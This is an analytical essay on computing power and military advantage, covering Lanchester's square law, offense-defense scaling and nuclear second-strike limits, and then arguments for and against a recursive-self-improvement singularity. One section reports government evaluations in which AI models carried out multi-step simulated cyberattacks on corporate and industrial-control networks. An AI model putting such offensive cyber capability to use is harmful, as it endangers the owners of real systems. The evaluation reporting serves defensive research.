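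Kurzweil thought that combat would require more than raw computing power. He sorted problems into three levels. At the first level are games such as noughts and crosses, which a computer can search to the end. At the second is chess, which it can't search completely, but a partial search with enough computing power matches human play. He placed combat at the third level, where machines also need to recognise patterns and devise their own tactics.

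He expected the trends to mature several decades into this century, so some of his predictions may still come true. His predictions about weapons have been mostly accurate. He foresaw that aircraft near the fighting would not need pilots, and that tanks and ships would be vulnerable unless intelligent weapons defended them. The war in Ukraine supports much of this, though air forces still use piloted fighters. He also expected secure communications to become critical, and jamming is now a standard defence against drones. Lasers have entered service only in small numbers, and nobody fields the particle beams he thought likely.

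His predictions about the effects of such weapons have been less accurate. He wrote that geography would have almost no importance within several decades. In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, American forces used AI to help find targets. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a few drone strikes and mines, as the historian Ferguson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Small forces could do this because the strait is narrow and ships have no other way out of the Persian Gulf.

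Kurzweil also imagined wars in which machines would fight each other in some remote place and the side that lost its machines would have to submit. He thought such wars might kill relatively few people. AI has made drones more lethal in Ukraine, and Ferguson describes the death rate at the front there as exceptionally high by historical standards.

### The Cold War as a test

Iraq was weaker than the coalition in almost everything, so the Gulf War can't show how much computers mattered. The Cold War is a better test, because the Soviet Union was the United States' military equal in many respects but remained behind in computing. RANE (2015), a risk-analysis company, says the Soviets were on average a few years behind the United States and Japan for most of the period. It attributes the lag to a Soviet system that directed research almost entirely at defence. In the United States, military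 money paid for early integrated circuits, but a consumer market then paid for further improvement.

If Soviet computers had stayed a fixed number of years behind American ones, the ratio of American to Soviet computing power would have stayed constant between 1965 and 1985, while the absolute gap grew about a thousandfold. During that period the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear weapons, and by the end of the 1970s it had more warheads than the United States. It would have fallen far behind if military advantage had grown with the absolute gap. Many other things changed in those years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing, but it is hard to reconcile with an advantage that doubles every two years.

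American designers used early electronic computers for the calculations behind the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Better computers can therefore explain a lead of at most three years. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb had lasted only four years, from 1945 to 1949. In *Singularity Race*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, Hopkins (2022) lists nuclear weapons among five military revolutions that favoured the first to adopt them until others followed.

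Better computing also made missiles more accurate. A standard measure of a warhead's effect on a hardened target, such as an underground missile silo, is

K = Y^(2/3) / d²

where Y is the explosive yield and d is the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance multiplies K by 4, and so does making the warhead eight times as powerful. Soviet designers could therefore make up for poorer guidance with heavier warheads, which took no computing power on board the missile. Accuracy also has diminishing returns, because once a warhead is almost certain to destroy the silo, landing closer adds nothing.

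The American lead was more visible in sensing. By the end of the Cold War, NATO could survey a battlefield electronically and planned to strike Soviet forces and supplies far behind the front. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde call the benefits largely speculative, since NATO never used the system against the Soviet army. The United States did use an early version in the Vietnam War, which North Vietnam won with almost no computers. American computers processed signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supply routes, but the project was expensive and the enemy easily fooled it. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde judge it mildly successful at best.

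In Europe, NATO had better electronics but still relied on nuclear weapons to counter much larger Soviet ground forces. The computing gap may have mattered more outside the military. RANE says that the Soviet Union kept up in some defence industries but fell far behind elsewhere, and that its lack of a consumer industry contributed to its collapse.

### Numbers against effectiveness

The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of battle during the First World War that shows why better machines may not offset larger numbers. Two forces of size A and B shoot at each other, and every unit can aim at any enemy unit. If each unit of A destroys α enemy units per hour, and each unit of B destroys β, then

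dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes their right-hand sides equal. It follows that

αA² − βB²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, A still has units left when B has none. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

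Suppose Blue has 1,000 tanks, Red has 1,400, and the tanks are equally good. Red's strength is 1.96 million and Blue's is 1 million, so Red wins with about 980 tanks left. If better computers double the effectiveness of Blue's tanks, Blue's strength rises to 2 million and it narrowly wins, with about 140 left. Doubling effectiveness offsets an enemy with 1.4 times the numbers. Blue would need four times the effectiveness to offset twice the numbers, and nine times the effectiveness to offset three times the numbers.

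In the model, compute affects α and β, which depend on how quickly a unit finds a target, how often it fires and how often it hits. Some of these gains have a ceiling. If better aiming raises the chance of a hit from 20% to 80%, effectiveness quadruples, but raising it from there to 100% adds only another quarter. Nobody has a general figure for how effectiveness depends on compute. If each tenfold increase in compute doubled effectiveness, a side with a thousand times its enemy's compute would be eight times as effective and could match an enemy with 2.8 times as many units.

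If both sides' computers improve, α and β rise together. Multiplying both by eight leaves the winner and the number of survivors unchanged, but the battle ends in an eighth of the time. In this model, as in the ratio form of the contest function, the leader gains no advantage when both sides improve by the same factor.

The square law does not apply when units fire into an area without seeing their targets. A larger force then also gives the enemy more to hit, so strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers rather than by their square, and doubling effectiveness offsets twice the numbers. Computers may help most when they let one side aim while its enemy still fires blindly, because the two sides then fight under different laws. For the same reason, the weaker side has much to gain from hiding, as the North Vietnamese did.

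### The parts of war that computers don't speed up

Computers can speed up sensing, choosing targets and planning. In Iran, the United States used Anthropic's Claude together with Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in the first four days, or about one every three minutes. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's part in the strikes.

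The steps that computers don't speed up soon limit how fast the whole process can go. Suppose that finding a target and planning the strike take 20 hours, and loading an aircraft and flying there take four. If faster computers halve the finding and planning time every two years, the first ten years save more than 19 hours and the next ten save 36 minutes. However fast the computers become, the whole process takes at least four hours, a sixth of the original time.

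Faster targeting also uses up weapons faster. An army with 10,000 guided missiles that fires 500 a day runs out in 20 days, and if its computers find twice as many targets, it can run out in ten. According to Ferguson, targeting in the war with Iran was so fast that the United States used up an alarming share of its stocks of certain munitions, which will take many months to replace. More computing power can improve the design of a missile factory, but it doesn't supply the explosives or the trained workers.

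Even unlimited missiles would not guarantee a political result. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde use the military historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency (saving time and labour) and efficacy (achieving the purpose of the war). In Afghanistan, Western forces targeted insurgents on an industrial scale without much reducing their ability to retake the country. The US military also sent teams to study local society, but commanders largely set their work aside, partly because it did not fit a process built on sensor data, which can show where enemies are but not why they fight or what would make them stop.

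In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the side with far more computing power lost, which counts against Kurzweil's view that superior computing decides wars. These examples don't show that computerised targeting is useless, since the losing side might have done worse without it.

### When attack and defence both grow

In Lanchester's model, equal progress on both sides does not change which side has the advantage. But Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that equal growth can change which side benefits when one side attacks and the other has to defend many places at once.

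The first example is an invasion across a border with ten sectors, each with room for at most ten brigades from each side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its brigades evenly. The attacker fills as many sectors as it can. Defenders fight from cover, so each defending brigade in an attacked sector stops two attacking brigades.

| Brigades on each side | Sectors attacked | Defenders per sector | Attacking brigades that get through |
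|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row. At first, larger armies help the attacker, because it can concentrate its forces while the defender is thin everywhere. Once the defender has enough brigades to hold every sector, the attacker can't get through anywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. (The share of the attacking army that gets through falls from the start, but they count the number, because that better reflects what an invader can do afterwards.)

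Before the Second World War, France fortified much of its border with Germany but not its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much. In 1944 the Allies used deception to make the Germans spread their forces along the French coast. A much larger German army could have defended every likely beach, while the Allied forces were already congested on at least one of the beaches where they landed.

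Their second example is the search for flaws in software. An attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found, since the defender fixes those it knows about. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and the two searches are independent, then the attacker can expect

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Take N = 100 and let both sides' effort double repeatedly, as it might if computers did the searching.

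| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker with equal effort | Usable flaws for an attacker with twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 20 | 16 | 32 |
| 40 | 24 | 48 |
| 80 | 16 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column the attacker always puts in twice the defender's effort, yet its advantage first grows and then disappears. The outcome depends on how much of the system the defender has searched, and neither the ratio of compute nor the absolute gap predicts it. Moore's Law can therefore increase an attacker's advantage for a time and later remove it, even when both sides' computers improve equally.

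To succeed eventually, the defender must find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, and users must install the repairs. If half the users never installed them, the attacker could keep using every flaw against those users. It helps the defender if both sides search with similar tools, because they will then tend to find the same flaws. When Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed their assumptions, for instance by letting the two searches overlap or by giving effort diminishing returns, the basic pattern remained.

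Missile defence probably never reaches the defensive stage. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. On average, that is 0.4 missiles out of 10, 4 out of 100 and 40 out of 1,000, so the ship is worse off when both sides fire more. To reverse this, the defender would have to fill every possible path with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Swarms of defending drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and each attack several targets, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

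### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Software defenders still seem to be in the early part of the curve. Ferguson notes that Mythos Preview, an AI model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. When old, well-studied software still contains such flaws, better searching should help attackers before it helps defenders.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks improves. Its main test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, and later 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and varied the number of tokens each could use, a rough measure of the compute spent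 on an attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* added results for newer models.

| Model | Date | Tokens per attempt | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 |

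Over eighteen months, newer models completed about eight more steps with the same number of tokens. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens added about six steps. Across the seven models, progress rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, as in chess and weather forecasting. The person running the model needed no special skill to get the extra steps.

More compute doesn't always make up for a weaker model, though. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same network with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. A later version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but near the top of the scale. On a separate set of 71 shorter security tasks, all ten models tested were still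 improving at 50 million tokens.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the company network simulation, in three of ten attempts. The later version did so in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network simulation in three of ten.

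AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, about five times as fast as Moore's Law. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI held the tokens per task at 2.5 million, so the improvement came from better models rather than longer attempts. The estimates for the newest models are rough because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

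In these tests, the models started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building tests that include active defenders. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, AISI has shown the attacker's effort rising quickly while the defender's stays at zero. Defenders can use the same models, and AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes engineers using them to look for weaknesses in the institute's own systems.

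Defenders may have little time to do this before the capability spreads. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by four to seven months in cyber tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Ferguson cites the argument that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must repair them all, and that repairing a flaw takes longer than finding one with AI. He expects attackers to have the advantage in the short run but thinks it may later return to defenders.

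### Nuclear retaliation as a ceiling

Even if better computers would let a country win every battle, it might not dare to start a war against a rival that could respond by destroying its cities with nuclear weapons. The ability to retaliate after being attacked first is called a second-strike capability, and it limits what a superior opponent can gain, however large its lead in computing power.

To remove the limit, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker's chance of sinking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That rises to about 90% if the chance for each submarine is 99%, and to about 99% if it is 99.9%. Even a 10% risk that at least one submarine survives is serious, because a single submarine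 can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

Missile defence would not make up for failing to sink a submarine. If a surviving submarine launched 100 warheads and the defence stopped 96% of them, four would still get through. The rival can also add submarines. If it had 20 and the attacker had a 90% chance of sinking each, the chance of sinking them all would fall to 12%. The defender partly chooses how hard the attacker's task is, as it does with the length of a cipher's key, though adding a submarine costs far more than adding a bit to a key.

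AI might weaken second-strike forces by finding them. Submarines survive because the sea is large and noisy, but a computer might combine data from many underwater sensors to pick out a faint sound that people would miss. If this method worked against one submarine, it might work against all of them, so assuming that each search is independent could overstate their safety.

More computing power cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. Submarines whose missiles have a range of several thousand kilometres can hide in millions of square kilometres of ocean, and to destroy them all, an attacker would need a network of sensors and weapons within reach of every submarine. A country that suspects such a network exists can look for the sensors, use decoys or keep its submarines in waters it controls.

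Mobile launchers on land are easier to see, since satellites can photograph them and AI can search the pictures much faster than people can. Keeping track of them is harder. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour can reach anywhere within 25 kilometres of its last known position, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. The attacker would have to follow every launcher continuously and redirect its missiles in flight. Faster computers would help with both tasks, but they wouldn't add satellites or shorten the missiles' flight.

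An attacker could also try to disable the command systems that would order retaliation. Naveen Krishnan, whom Ferguson quotes, compared Mythos to the atomic bomb and argued that it "calls into question all prior cyber deterrence logic". His claim is about cyber deterrence, though, and a break-in at an ordinary company is weak evidence about systems that governments isolate from public networks. Some forces can also act without orders from home. British missile submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells their commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

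All three routes require near-certainty that an operation will succeed, though nobody can rehearse it against the real opponent. The best model in AISI's tests failed to finish in four of ten attempts, on a network without defenders. Unlike a thief, a government that attacks a nuclear power can't accept that failure rate and try again. Future systems may become far more reliable, but a leader would still have to trust predictions about an enemy that had been trying to deceive them.

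Nuclear deterrence limits some gains from computing power more than others. Henry Kissinger pointed out in 1957 that a threat of all-out nuclear war lacks credibility because carrying it out would be so disastrous. A country is unlikely to risk its own destruction over a stolen design or a minor border dispute, so a rival with better computers can still gain from espionage, cyberattacks and small wars. This limit doesn't apply against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

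Trying to overcome nuclear deterrence could also provoke the war that deterrence prevents. A government that expects to lose its second-strike capability may prepare to launch on the first warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. It may also act before its rival's lead grows. Ferguson suggests that China, fearing a disabling American cyberattack, might try to take control of Taiwan, where factories make nearly all the most advanced chips. The United States would then lose the source of much of its computing advantage.

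## The feedback that a singularity would need

Moore's Law can make computers a million times faster in forty years, but exponential growth alone never reaches a singularity in the strict sense. Reaching one would require premise 5, that computing power feeds back into its own growth.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Let C be the amount of compute, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dC/dt = aCᵖ

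where a is a constant and p, the feedback exponent, measures how strongly existing compute speeds up the growth of compute. If p is 0, existing compute makes no difference, and the total rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, the total grows in proportion to its size, like money earning compound interest. If p is 2, twice the compute grows four times as fast.

Dividing both sides by Cᵖ and integrating from a starting amount C₀ gives, for any p except 1,

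C^(1−p) = C₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)at

If p is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and C grows as a power of time. With p = ½, for instance, it eventually grows as the square of time. C has no ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is exactly 1, the integration gives C = C₀e^(at) instead. This is the Moore's Law curve, on which every doubling takes the same time.

If p is above 1, the exponent 1 − p is negative. The left-hand side is then 1 divided by C^(p−1), and the right-hand side falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero at

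T = 1 / [(p − 1) × a × C₀^(p−1)]

One divided by a number reaches zero only if the number becomes infinite, so compute becomes infinite at time T. Any p above 1 therefore leads to a singularity, though it may be far off. In the table, every curve starts at 1 unit and takes two years to double for the first time.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Compute after 20 years | Time until infinite |
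|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 11 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 26 | Never |
| 1 | The same | 1,024 | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 65,000 | 30 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | Already infinite | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | Already infinite | 4 years |

Past growth that fits p = 1 doesn't show that any feedback exists. Compute would also double every two years if engineers using only pencil and paper improved chips by 41% a year.

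A singularity in the loose sense doesn't need p to be above 1. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought that machine intelligence might shorten the doubling time again, to a month or even a week. An economy that doubled every week would still be finite, but it would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks, and people could hardly steer it.

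### Researchers who run on their own chips

Hutter's most compelling argument for a singularity, which he traces to Solomonoff, supposes that the researchers who design computers are themselves programs. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) worked through the argument's assumptions. Past growth fits two laws, one in which compute doubles every two calendar years and one in which it doubles every two years of researchers' work. Nobody can tell from the record which law holds, because human researchers have always worked at human speed. The two laws give different forecasts once the researchers run on the chips they design.

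Each doubling of speed halves the calendar time that the next one takes, so researchers who start at human speed need a total of

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

because each term covers half of what is still missing from 4. In the growth equation, this is the case p = 2. The progress made in a year of work is proportional to C, as on any exponential, and the number of years of work that fit into a calendar year is also proportional to C. (If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously instead of once per doubling, they would need only 2.9 years.)

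The researchers would not notice any acceleration. Every doubling would still take two years as they experienced time, and Yudkowsky says they would just see the planets slow down in the sky.

To an outside observer, the eleventh doubling would take 17 hours and the twenty-first would take one minute. In that minute the researchers would have to invent a new generation of chips, build a factory, make the chips and start running on them. Yudkowsky therefore had to assume that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips, that customers and investors run on the chips too, and that hardware has not reached its physical limits. He said the scenario was not the least bit realistic and used it only to show what strong feedback does to a growth curve.

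### What faster computers do for chip designers

Chip designers already use computers, so some feedback exists. To judge its strength, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He put the doubling time of Moore's Law at 18 months and guessed that it would become about 19 months with the old machines and 17 with the new ones. Ten years of progress at the 18-month rate multiplies compute by about 100, so by his estimate a hundredfold increase in compute would speed up chip research by only 6%. The same increase would speed up the researchers' work a hundredfold if they ran on the chips themselves.

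Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and spend a little more on them, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem.

Chip research has become much harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their estimate that the semiconductor industry's research productivity falls by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years. Moore's Law kept its pace because the industry kept adding researchers.

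Growth models combine these effects in a condition on the return to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure this return by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. The 18-fold rise in effort took place between 1971 and 2014. In that time, Moore's Law gives about 21 doublings of density, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. The feedback can sustain itself if

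return to research × doublings of effort caused by each doubling of compute > 1

With a return of about 5, the feedback from computers to chip design can sustain itself only if each doubling of compute raises research effort by at least 14%. Yudkowsky's guess implies an increase of less than 1%. If he was even roughly right, the feedback is far too weak, and Moore's Law would have slowed down long ago without the extra researchers.

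But if the researchers run on their own chips, each doubling of compute doubles the research effort, which is far more than the 14% required. If ideas kept getting harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured, infinity would come after about 4.7 years instead of 4. Their finding is good evidence that Moore's Law is not already a runaway process, but it hardly weakens Solomonoff's scenario, which depends on whether everything else that goes into making chips can speed up too.

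### Experiments, factories and energy

Suppose designing a generation of chips takes a year, and building the factory and getting it to work takes another. If faster researchers halve the design time with every generation but the factory always takes a year, the doublings take 24 months, 18, 15, 13.5 and so on, but never less than 12. Infinitely many doublings no longer fit into a finite time, and growth settles into an ordinary exponential, twice as fast as Moore's Law. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the similar example of a process in which nine-tenths can speed up and the rest can't, so the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

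Developers can install better algorithms on existing chips without waiting for a factory, so AI research is a better candidate for fast feedback than chip design. But testing new algorithms takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments. A thousand programs generating proposals for improvements would still have to share the same chips to test them. Economists have tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

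Some algorithms also pay off only on larger machines. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, an AI's capability equals

T × min(A, T)

where T is the compute used in training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further adds nothing until someone buys more compute.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If two steps each use half the training compute, and AI improves only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the part AI can't improve.

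Companies can get past some of these obstacles by buying more chips, and better AI earns them money to do so. This is also a feedback loop, but a slower one, because it depends on factories, power stations and planning permission. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If spending on chips kept growing at its recent pace, it would be limited by the world's total supply of electricity and money within a generation.

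### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Philosophers have mostly debated a version of premise 5 about intelligence instead of computing power. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

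Good's reasoning doesn't say how much better each new machine would be. Walsh points out that if every improvement is half as large as the one before, infinitely many of them may only double the machine's intelligence. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that shrinking improvements can also add up without limit, as in the series

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

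He is right that the series grows without bound, but it grows too slowly to be called an explosion. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If each generation of machines took a week to design the next, intelligence would need 237 years to pass 10 times its starting level.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, tried to fill this gap in Good's argument. He divided the process into three stages: AI at the human level, AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing prevents it. A critic who heard him present the argument complained in Rationally Speaking (2009) that he refused to define any of the three terms. Chalmers and Hutter both thought the most likely defeater was that people, or the machines,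 would not want to continue.

The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. Intelligence grows exponentially if every generation takes the same time, and reaches a singularity in the strict sense only if the generations get shorter fast enough.

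Chalmers supported the thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same returns would continue through many generations. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

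Walsh also distinguishes doing a task well from improving one's own ability to do it. Yampolskiy answers that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, but he concedes that Walsh's distinction is probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. Some of Walsh's evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2016 that programs had become better at recognising speech but had not improved their own learning algorithms. Ten years later, AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, so at least some of the models' ability does carry over to improving AI.

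### Whether speed is enough

Walsh's best-known argument is that although computers are faster than brains, and Moore's Law keeps increasing their advantage, a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. If Walsh is right, more computing power does not keep producing better results, which undermines premise 4 and, through it, premise 5.

Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment. He argues that a dog's brain works much like a human one, and that with thousands of years of training the dog might learn to play a decent game. He adds that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but would be able to if it ran fast enough. The comparison is weak because the speech-recognition program already exists and only has to run faster, whereas nobody has written an equivalent program for the dog.

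Yudkowsky agrees with Walsh on this point. He says that a chimpanzee can't do in 100 years what a person does in 95, even though the two share 95% of their genes. But the objection doesn't defeat the argument from shrinking doublings, because that argument starts with researchers who can already design chips and only have to do the same work faster. The dog example counts against the expectation that Moore's Law will create such researchers merely by speeding up programs that can't do research.

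Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a society of programs and everything around it sped up equally, its members would live as before, but people outside would soon be unable to follow its activity. He doubts that either group would see an explosion of intelligence.

### What a machine can't learn by thinking

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacked premise 5 by asking what a machine could improve about itself. He started from a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014,

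dI/dt = O / R

where I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If the system does its own research, O rises with I. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially, as in the case p = 1. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel, and intelligence grows only linearly, as in the case p = 0.

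Benthall argued that recalcitrance would be high for prediction, which a system needs for almost any other goal. In his model, a machine starts with some beliefs and uses the rules of probability to adjust them to new data. It can make this calculation more accurate, up to an exact answer, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its initial beliefs without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get better data.

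Suppose a machine has data from 100 tosses of a bent coin that lands heads about half the time. Its best estimate of the chance of heads has a typical error of about five percentage points, however powerful the machine is. It needs another 300 tosses to halve the error.

Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised several objections. One wrote that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which most people already accept, and that an explosion could still happen if the limit lies far above human intelligence. Another said that reasoning consists largely of finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce, and that a machine can learn better starting beliefs from experience. The same reader added that a machine with internet access would have far more data than it could process, so a shortage of data would not hold it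 back at first.

This reader also claimed that recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence for Benthall's argument to work. Ruling out a strict singularity requires less than that, because in Bostrom's formula p stays below 1 if recalcitrance rises as any positive power of intelligence. But growth could still be very fast. If recalcitrance grew only as the tenth root of intelligence, intelligence would grow as the tenth power of time.

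Benthall wrote that his argument was not decisive, which some readers found hard to reconcile with the word "refuting" in his subtitle. His model limits what a machine can achieve by rewriting its own code in isolation, but it applies much less to a machine whose owners keep giving it more chips and data.

### Two readings of Moore's Law

Thorstad disputes the claim that a long period of accelerating growth will leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he doesn't find it. He doubts premise 5 because ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks can slow growth. He also challenges premise 2 with physical limits, and premise 4 with evidence that performance grows much more slowly than computing power.

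Bostrom used Moore's Law as evidence for explosive growth. If a roughly constant research effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each additional unit of capacity takes less effort than the last, so recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. A machine that supplied the research effort itself would then follow the curve with p = 2. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's Law rose 18-fold.

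Allowing for the 18-fold rise in research effort lowers Bostrom's p only from 2 to about 1.8, which still leads to a singularity. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort behind each additional unit of density fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point against Bloom and colleagues. A doubling now adds millions of times as much density as one did in the early 1970s, so it seems odd to say that progress has become harder because it takes more researchers.

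Thorstad's other, stronger objection is that Moore's Law describes transistor counts, while Bostrom's argument depends on intelligence having doubled every 18 months. Transistor counts on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites records from chess and weather forecasting, where each doubling of compute brought a roughly constant gain. If a machine's contribution to research also rose by a constant amount per doubling, research effort would soon grow too slowly to keep p above 1.

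An advocate of the explosion can answer that more compute also provides more researchers. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a program, even if no copy is more intelligent than before. But extra researchers get in one another's way, and some work has to happen in order. Yudkowsky remarks that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. So the disagreement is about how much research effort grows when compute doubles, which transistor counts don't measure.

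Thorstad accepts that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not greatly hinder research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge. Much of his case is therefore compatible with a short burst of rapid growth.

### AI research in 2026

AI programs now do part of the work of AI research, so people can try to measure the feedback directly. Most of the available figures are self-reported, either by the companies or by the people who use the programs. Cunningham and colleagues collected these:

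| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain that Anthropic staff attribute to Claude | About 4-fold | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
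| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Productivity gain that technical workers report | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | Survey by METR, which tests AI models, May 2026 |

None of these measures research progress. Writing more lines of code doesn't necessarily mean finding better algorithms, and a share can grow 100-fold if it starts close to zero. People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

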